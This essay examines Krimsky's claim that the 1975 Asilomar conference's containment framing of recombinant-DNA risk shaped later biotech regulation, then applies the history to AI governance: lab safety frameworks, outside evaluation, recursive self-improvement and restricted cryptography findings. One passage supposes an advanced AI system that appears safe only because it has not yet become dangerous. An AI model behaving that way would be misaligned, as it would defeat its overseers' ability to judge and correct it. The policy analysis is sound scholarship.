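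Biogen at first tried to avoid rules of this kind. It grew out of a 1978 meeting of scientists in Geneva and spread its laboratories across several countries so that no single government could delay it. Walter Gilbert, a founder who worked at Harvard, did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared delays at home.

In January 1980 Biogen decided to open an American laboratory. One investor warned that the Cambridge committee would restrict its work, but the company's American scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard or MIT. The vice president for finance looked at nearby cities. He found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden were uneasy about the work. He concluded that Cambridge was better despite its stricter rules, because the dispute there was over and nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would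 do.

By then the Cambridge city committee had lost so many members that it could hardly operate, and Biogen's letter of enquiry revealed that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. The company worked with the city on a replacement that would cover manufacturing as well as research.

Krimsky himself warned at the hearings that no federal regulation restrained companies, and recommended that they pay for state-certified consultants to monitor their waste water. Sewage was a real difficulty because many buildings near the site relied on wooden pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it, and accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. But it would not accept a permit that came up for review every year, since it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. The council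 passed the ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with an annual inspection in place of the annual review.

Another firm, the Genetics Institute, met opposition in towns without rules. In early 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville came to discuss its plan for a laboratory there. One alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel if the subject had frightened the scientists themselves five years earlier. The firm gave up on the site and moved to Boston, where residents of the Mission Hill neighbourhood were already fighting a hospital power plant and quickly organised against the laboratory too. Boston passed an ordinance much like the Cambridge one. In 1982 the Genetics Institute settled in Cambridge.

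Scheffler explains the later spread of local rules partly by the needs of banks. Laboratories could cost four times as much as offices, and a young company without products had little to offer as security. Lenders and landlords wanted to know that angry neighbours would not halt a project, so they asked Cambridge for documents showing that a firm had passed the city's review. In the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, began offering towns a model ordinance based on the Cambridge rules. In 2009 it started grading towns from bronze to platinum, and the clearest way to earn platinum was to pass such an ordinance. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had their own rDNA rules.

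A history that covers only federal regulation leaves out the binding rules for private companies in the place where the American industry became most concentrated. It also gets the companies' interests partly wrong. Krimsky's argument implies that firms benefited from defining risk as a matter of containment because this led to light regulation, but Biogen chose stricter rules over uncertain ones.

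The same evidence also supports Krimsky because it shows that including more people in the decision did little to broaden the question they considered. Cambridge let clerical workers and neighbourhood leaders take part, and they still wrote rules about containment. In their 1977 report, they placed the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside the board's task. Later towns mostly copied the NIH Guidelines, and the industry's model ordinance gave approval power to boards of health rather than public hearings.

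Greater Boston may also be unusual. Its companies wanted to stay near two universities, which gave the city some bargaining power. In California, Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere, and Berkeley-based Cetus put its rDNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. Scheffler expects that Asilomar's legacy developed differently in other regions.

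Some large companies also wanted more regulation at the federal level. The industry's trade association told Levidow and Carr in 1995 that rules were warranted while companies lacked experience in the field. Levidow and Carr add that firms wanted the EPA involved partly for public credibility. In the book chapter *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)*, Miller gives the less flattering explanation that big firms could afford the paperwork and small rivals could not. Miller describes how the association and Monsanto fought a 1995 proposal in Congress to stop the EPA from regulating whole crop plants that another agency already covered. Miller has campaigned against these rules for decades, and the chapter is openly hostile to the association. But both accounts make it hard to argue that the industry always lobbied as one for lighter rules.

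### Europe started from containment too

European scientists took part in Asilomar, and their governments also adopted containment rules for laboratories. Yet the European Union later adopted process-based rules for released organisms. A British advisory committee complained in a 2013 report, which Kershen and Miller quote, that these rules covered some techniques and not others, regardless of the harm the organisms could do.

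In *Between Risk and Precaution*, Jasanoff describes the European approach as a series of steps, with particular hurdles for a company to clear at each one instead of a single final approval. The precautions continue once the product is on the market. The United States had decided by the mid-1980s to consider only biophysical risks, and its regulators concluded in most cases that engineered crops posed no new kind of risk.

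Throughout the 1970s the United States was usually ahead of Europe in identifying and controlling pollutants, and critics accused the EPA of too much caution. A general American willingness to take risks therefore does not explain the difference. Something changed in the 1980s, after the United States and Europe had both adopted containment. The definition agreed at Asilomar was therefore not enough to produce light rules for commercial products, though it could still have been one of several causes in the United States.

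Broader definitions may have survived better in Europe. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Christina Brandt's 2025 study of West Germany and the United States, begins before rDNA, in the 1960s, when prominent American scientists were promoting the redesign of humanity. The geneticist Hermann Muller imagined copying people like Einstein and Lincoln by putting the nucleus of one of their cells into a human egg. German philosophers, sociologists and some biologists saw such ideas as a continuation of Nazi eugenics.

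Brandt argues that Asilomar narrowed this older discussion to laboratory safety. In West Germany the wider fears remained prominent, and in the late 1970s and 1980s people discussed rDNA together with cloning, embryo research and in-vitro fertilisation. In 1985 Rainer Flöhl, the only German journalist at Asilomar, published a book on whether genetic research was a curse or a blessing. Molecular biologists protested that the public was mixing up unrelated subjects and repeating science fiction. Brandt finds this ironic because scientists had put forward many of those ideas themselves.

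This is good evidence for Krimsky's claim that the meeting narrowed the subject, but weaker evidence about regulation. Brandt found that the German debate was far more intense than those in France and Britain, but all three countries came under the same European rules, so national memories of eugenics can't fully explain the regulation. Those rules are also changing. Davies (2026) reports in *EU passes gene editing regulation* that the European Union has adopted faster approvals for gene-edited plants.

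### Frost bacteria and the complaint of over-regulation

In the ice-minus experiments of the 1980s, a regulatory system built on containment had to deal with deliberate release. *Pseudomonas syringae* is a common bacterium that lives on plants and carries a protein that helps ice form. Scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, and in industry removed the gene for that protein. They hoped that spraying the altered bacteria on a crop would displace the ordinary ones and reduce frost damage. They planned to test this on small fenced plots of potatoes and strawberries in northern California.

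Containment was no help in judging such a test, which both NIH and the EPA reviewed. The EPA had no law written for engineered microbes, so it classified the altered bacterium as a pesticide because it considered the ordinary one a pest. Miller, who wrote the Food and Drug Administration's analysis of the proposal, says that scientists inside and outside the EPA unanimously considered the risk negligible. He also points out that researchers could test bacteria with the same trait on less than ten acres without review if they had made them by older methods. He says the engineered bacteria proved safe and effective in the field trials, but nobody brought them to market.

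Miller blames regulation for that, and he may be right, but he took part in the events and has a long-standing grievance. His comparison with the older methods is harder to dismiss. If the concern was what the bacteria would do on a strawberry plant, it made little sense to review the engineered version for a long time and the version made by older methods not at all.

Miller draws a general lesson from such cases that is almost the opposite of Krimsky's. In a section headed "Biotech Regulation's Original Sin", he argues that scientists with no background in agriculture raised hypothetical fears in the 1970s, that NIH responded with rules triggered by the technique alone, and that later regulators copied the mistake. Krimsky and Miller agree that the decisions of the mid-1970s shaped later regulation, but Miller thinks those decisions made the rules for commercial products too strict.

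The critics offer several figures:

- A new engineered trait introduced between 2008 and 2012 cost $136 million to discover, develop and get authorised. Regulatory testing and registration made up $35.1 million of this, or about 26 per cent. Miller takes these numbers from an industry survey reported by an employee of DuPont.
- A field trial of an engineered plant costs 10 to 20 times as much as the same trial of a nearly identical conventional one, according to Conko and Miller.
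- From January 2010 to June 2013 the average decision on a crop took 372 days in Brazil, 771 in Canada and 1,210 in the United States. Kershen and Miller add that American reviews had averaged six months in the 1990s.

About $101 million of the $136 million had nothing to do with regulation, but the remaining $35 million is a lot for a university or a small firm, especially for a crop with a small market. Conko and Miller report that American field trials of engineered fruit, vegetables and other horticultural crops fell from about 120 in 1999 to about 20 in 2003.

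Erik Millstone, Andy Stirling and Dominic Glover of the University of Sussex replied to Kershen and Miller in *Regulating Genetic Engineering* (2015). They began with mad cow disease, which British officials had treated as equivalent to a sheep disease that people assumed was harmless. By June 2014, 177 Britons had died of the human form. Early precautions would have cost about £20 million, while the disease eventually cost the government more than £20 billion. If the precautions had worked, nobody would have seen evidence that the money was well spent.

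The example shows how damaging a false reassurance can be, but it doesn't show that engineered crops are similar. Millstone and colleagues make a stronger argument that a critic can't call a rule excessive without already knowing that the test it requires will find nothing, which only testing can establish for a new product. They also deny that scientists agree on safety, but the statement they cite, signed by more than 300 researchers, is weak evidence against repeated reviews by national academies.

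They also accuse companies of inconsistency for telling patent offices that genetic engineering is radically new and regulators that it is nothing special. This is a fair criticism of corporate rhetoric, but it proves little about risk, because an invention can be new without being dangerous. The reply does not dispute the cost figures.

"Light regulation" therefore needs a more exact definition before anyone can say what caused it. American rules for engineered crops were light in that Congress passed no new statute and agencies considered a narrow set of harms, but complying with them took a lot of time and money. Krimsky's argument can explain only why agencies considered such a narrow set of harms, and it is compatible with the time and expense that Miller describes.

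### American crop rules in 2026

The Department of Agriculture still asks narrow questions about engineered crops and follows a slow procedure. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) has regulated these crops since 1987 under its powers to control plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants. APHIS amended the rules six times before 2020, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and replaced them completely in May 2020 with the SECURE rule.

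A federal court in California struck that version down in December 2024, and APHIS then began restoring its earlier procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Whether the restored rules cover an organism depends largely on whether the developer used a plant pest to make it, as Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) explains. A developer who wants to sell a regulated crop freely must petition APHIS to deregulate it.

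The department may change course again. On 15 May 2026 it asked for public comments on whether engineered organisms pose materially different plant pest risks from conventional ones (National Law Review, 2026). It also asked whether the rules burden small developers disproportionately. Bergeson & Campbell (2026), a law firm, notes that the answers could inform further deregulation. Petitions continue under the restored rules. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes one that APHIS announced on 9 November. APHIS used to assess the environmental effects of granting such petitions, but it now argues that the law does not require it to.

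A decision of 4 August 2026 shows how narrow the test is. APHIS's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Multiple Herbicide Resistance* (2026) announced that Monsanto could sell, free of the agency's controls, a corn that tolerates several weedkillers, including dicamba and 2,4-D. APHIS had found that the corn was unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than the unmodified plant. That finding does not cover how much weedkiller farmers will spray on the corn. In the 1990s environmental groups asked the EPA to regulate herbicide-tolerant crops for their effect on herbicide use, and Levidow and Carr report that the EPA considered this unnecessary.

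## Asilomar as a model for governing AI, 2015 to 2026

By 2015, people worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) were looking for earlier cases in which scientists had acted on a danger before it did harm. Asilomar was an obvious candidate, and that year Katja Grace wrote her study of the meeting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI.

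### Grace's verdict on the meeting

Grace asked how closely Asilomar resembled efforts to prepare for AI, whether it had succeeded, and what else people could learn from it. To answer the first question, she chose six features after talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell. These features make work on AI risk look unpromising: the danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, predicting it takes complicated reasoning, the remedies have few other uses, people get little feedback on whether they work, and the work has to start at least fifteen years ahead.

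Asilomar had several of these features. The reasoning about engineered organisms was speculative, and nobody could safely learn by letting a few escape. But three of the five organisers went on to win Nobel Prizes, whereas AI researchers in 2015 rarely led the work on AI risk. The timing was the worst match. David Baltimore told Grace that the participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible.

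Grace concludes that the meeting achieved its immediate aims, but that the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked against real ones. She imagines an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance of an escape. If the organism gives people a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm. If it would destroy civilisation, they only extend the expected wait for the first escape from one month to two.

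She also doubts that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field on weak evidence of danger. Many wanted to get on with their experiments and keep regulators out, and some believed that nobody should constrain science at all.

Grace thinks the Asilomar meeting helped scientists avoid regulation. They wrote the guidelines themselves, could loosen them quickly, and never faced a federal law. She counts this as a benefit from the scientists' point of view, but writes that whether society gained depends on whether scientists or the government should regulate such work. She leaves that question open, while for Krimsky it was the main one.

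She cites his 2005 article once, in an endnote to a passage about how uncertain the risks were, and neither of the two sentences she quotes mentions industry. She takes her criticism of the narrow agenda, including its neglect of commerce, from his *Genetic Alchemy*, written more than twenty years before the article. Her study does not include the argument that Asilomar's definition of risk shaped the regulation of companies.

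### The 2017 principles and later uses

Later writers were often less careful than Grace. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites her study for the analogy between Asilomar and AI, but states that the 1975 measures "proved effective", which she had found hard to establish.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar that produced 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". Krimsky's complaint about a narrow agenda does not fit them well, because they call for sharing the economic benefits of AI widely and for avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. Both subjects resemble ones that the organisers of the 1975 conference left out. The principles were weak, however, because nobody had to follow them. In 1976 NIH could make scientists' advice a condition of funding, but no funder had comparable power over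 AI research.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recalls a 2017 event at Asilomar where a stranger opened a conversation by asking when the "intelligence explosion" would happen, meaning the point when AI systems start improving themselves very fast. Futurists at the time argued from abstract frameworks, while the biologists of 1975 had specific experiments waiting in their laboratories. By October 2026, self-improvement was arguably the main topic at a meeting held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, and attendees treated it as urgent. The difference in timing that Grace found in 2015 has therefore shrunk considerably.

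Recent proposals use Asilomar to support quite different policies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research, such as the 1975 limits on cloning toxin genes and DNA from dangerous microbes. Those limits covered a small part of the field, and most other work resumed. The proposed agreement would stop research at the centre of AI, a far larger sacrifice.

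In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the idea that countries must drop safety rules to win a race for AI. He uses Asilomar to answer the claim that such rules would hinder safety research by preventing the development of the advanced models researchers need to study. Citing Paul Berg's 2008 article in *Nature*, he says that Asilomar's moratorium and graded containment were followed by decades of productive research without a documented public health incident.

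The history supports part of this, since precautions did not ruin molecular biology. But the lack of incidents is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because the organisms were mostly harmless anyway. Abiri also believes that people would get no second chance with an AI system more capable than they are. If so, the 1975 method is hard to copy. NIH began with strict rules and relaxed them after several years of uneventful experiments, but a few uneventful years with such a system might show only that it had not yet become dangerous. Abiri wants governments to regulate AI, whereas many scientists at Asilomar hoped to make government regulation of their work unnecessary.

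Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, make a third use of Asilomar in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They worry that AI systems that could carry out research with little human help might spread dangerous knowledge. They cite Asilomar and the dispute over bird flu experiments that began in 2011 as precedents for self-regulation in which scientists accepted limits on sharing knowledge. The bird flu case fits because the dispute was about whether to publish results. Asilomar fits less well because the scientists there postponed experiments but did not agree to keep findings secret.

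Tomašev and colleagues suggest that researchers should reach sensitive AI systems only through monitored cloud services that verify their identity, which is a kind of containment for information. They also warn that the value of AI-driven science may be concentrated in a few rich companies and powerful states. But a company that sells cloud access to AI would find this restriction easier to accept than most other safety measures.

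### Green's comparison with technology ethics

The argument closest to Krimsky's is in Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021). Green, then at the University of Michigan, takes his account of Asilomar from a 2001 article by Susan Wright. In that account, the biologists left out the most controversial subjects to look united and responsible. They also wanted to govern themselves, so they turned genetic engineering into a technical problem that only biologists could discuss with authority.

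Green thinks technology companies and computer scientists are doing the same. His main example is an expert group that the European Commission set up to write ethical guidelines for AI. Four of its 52 members were ethicists, and many of the others represented industry. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed. Industry representatives wanted a more positive document, and the red lines were removed.

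In this example companies narrowed an agenda, but taking the red lines out of the guidelines did not prevent binding prohibitions. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI outright. Much the same happened with biotechnology, where Europe began with containment and still adopted broader rules for released organisms.

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, has for many years criticised the use of Asilomar as a model, and he returned to its legacy in *Science* in 2025, the year of the anniversary meeting. In *CRISPR Democracy*, which is about gene editing, he, Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha object to letting scientists decide which questions the public should discuss, a concern about authority more than safety.

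### Krimsky's argument applied to AI companies

Krimsky's article is about biotechnology, so any application to AI is an inference. Four questions help compare the two fields: who defined the risk, what they left out, who had to follow the rules, and what happened when companies began to commercialize the technology.

University biologists did most of the work of defining the risks in 1975, while in AI much of this work falls to the companies that build the most advanced systems. They publish safety frameworks, in which they specify which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic's policy, for example, has one threshold for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, a higher one for new kinds, and another for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

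Outsiders have some say. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and published an assessment in November 2026. It also judged that the company's August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers then have to trust the company's judgement about what they may see.

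The omissions differ from those of 1975, so AI companies have not simply repeated the biologists' definition of risk. Baltimore ruled military uses out of the discussion at Asilomar, while weapons are among the first things Anthropic's policy covers. Still, all three thresholds concern what a model can do, and none measures how many people lose their jobs, who receives the profits, or whether the public wants the system built at all.

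The NIH Guidelines bound anyone who took the agency's money, which Baltimore told Grace made up more than 90 per cent of research funding. An AI company's safety framework binds only that company, which can rewrite it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026, objects that the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Internal standards can still have an effect. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model after it did badly in safety tests.

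The comparison fails on the role of commerce. In 1975 universities did most rDNA research with public money, and companies entered the field later. The leading AI systems, however, are built by companies that were already in the field when the rules were being written. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for its public share offering that it had met its threshold for accelerated research.

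Krimsky's argument about conflict of interest is stronger for AI, where the conflict is more direct. The people who define the risk work for the businesses that the definition affects. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who expected voluntary agreement to be harder in a larger field with more commercial competition. Krimsky's historical claim, that a definition made by academics prepared the way for companies, fits AI less well. No such earlier stage exists to explain what AI companies do now, and their interests may be enough to explain it.

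Commercial interests do not always favour weak rules. Berg told Grace that biotechnology firms followed the voluntary guidelines more faithfully than almost any university, because angry neighbours could have picketed a careless plant and shut it down. Biogen's choice of Cambridge fits this account. AI companies have less to fear from neighbours, because a harmful model can reach people anywhere, and few of them live near the laboratory.

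### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A current case shows how the four questions apply. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies had found weaknesses and reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

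The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

The companies, like the biologists, treated the risk as one of escape. This time knowledge might escape, and there is no equivalent of biological containment for it. Nobody can weaken a mathematical result so that it fails outside the laboratory, and anyone with a copy can make more.

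Two companies and the NSA appear to have made the main decisions. The NSA is hardly neutral, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them. The restrictions bind only the two companies, and another laboratory might find the same weaknesses next month. That December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

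Restricting access also leaves open who will choose which banks, hospitals or governments hear about a weakness first, and who will pay to replace the affected systems. Krimsky thought a technical definition of risk pushes questions like these aside.

A university cryptographer with nothing to sell might also warn the people affected before publishing a serious weakness, so the secrecy doesn't prove self-interest. But the public can't judge whether the cryptographic weaknesses pose an immediate threat without seeing them, which the restrictions prevent. In 1975, anyone could read the list of postponed experiments and argue that it was too long or too short, as Science for the People and James Watson did from opposite sides.

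### The case for a narrow agenda in AI

The organisers of Asilomar said they reached agreement because they kept to science, and the same defence applies to AI. People who disagree completely about who should own AI companies can still agree on a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. If they had to settle the ownership question first, they might never agree on the test.

Broad agendas have their own problems. Green cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which largely agreed on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Few readers would object to these principles, but they were too general to guide an engineer's work, and the bodies that adopted them mostly had no power to stop a project. The 1976 rules were much narrower, but under them a biochemist who had been pouring bacterial cultures down the sink had to stop. Berg and the geneticist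 George Church both told Grace that better laboratory safety was among the most important results of Asilomar.

The technical dangers may also be real this time. Krimsky's criticism is easy to accept for *E. coli* K-12 because it turned out to be harmless, so spending time on other questions would have done little harm. If an AI system could help someone start a pandemic, a few months' delay in finding out could matter more than anything else on the agenda. In cryptography, too, someone has to work out which systems are vulnerable before anyone can decide who should pay to repair them.

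Krimsky accepted expert advice as one part of a policy. On that view, a company's tests of whether its model can help to build weapons are useful, but a government would be wrong to treat a pass as permission for everything else. A legislator who learns that a model cannot help to build a new biological weapon still has to decide what to do about a call centre that plans to replace its staff with the model.
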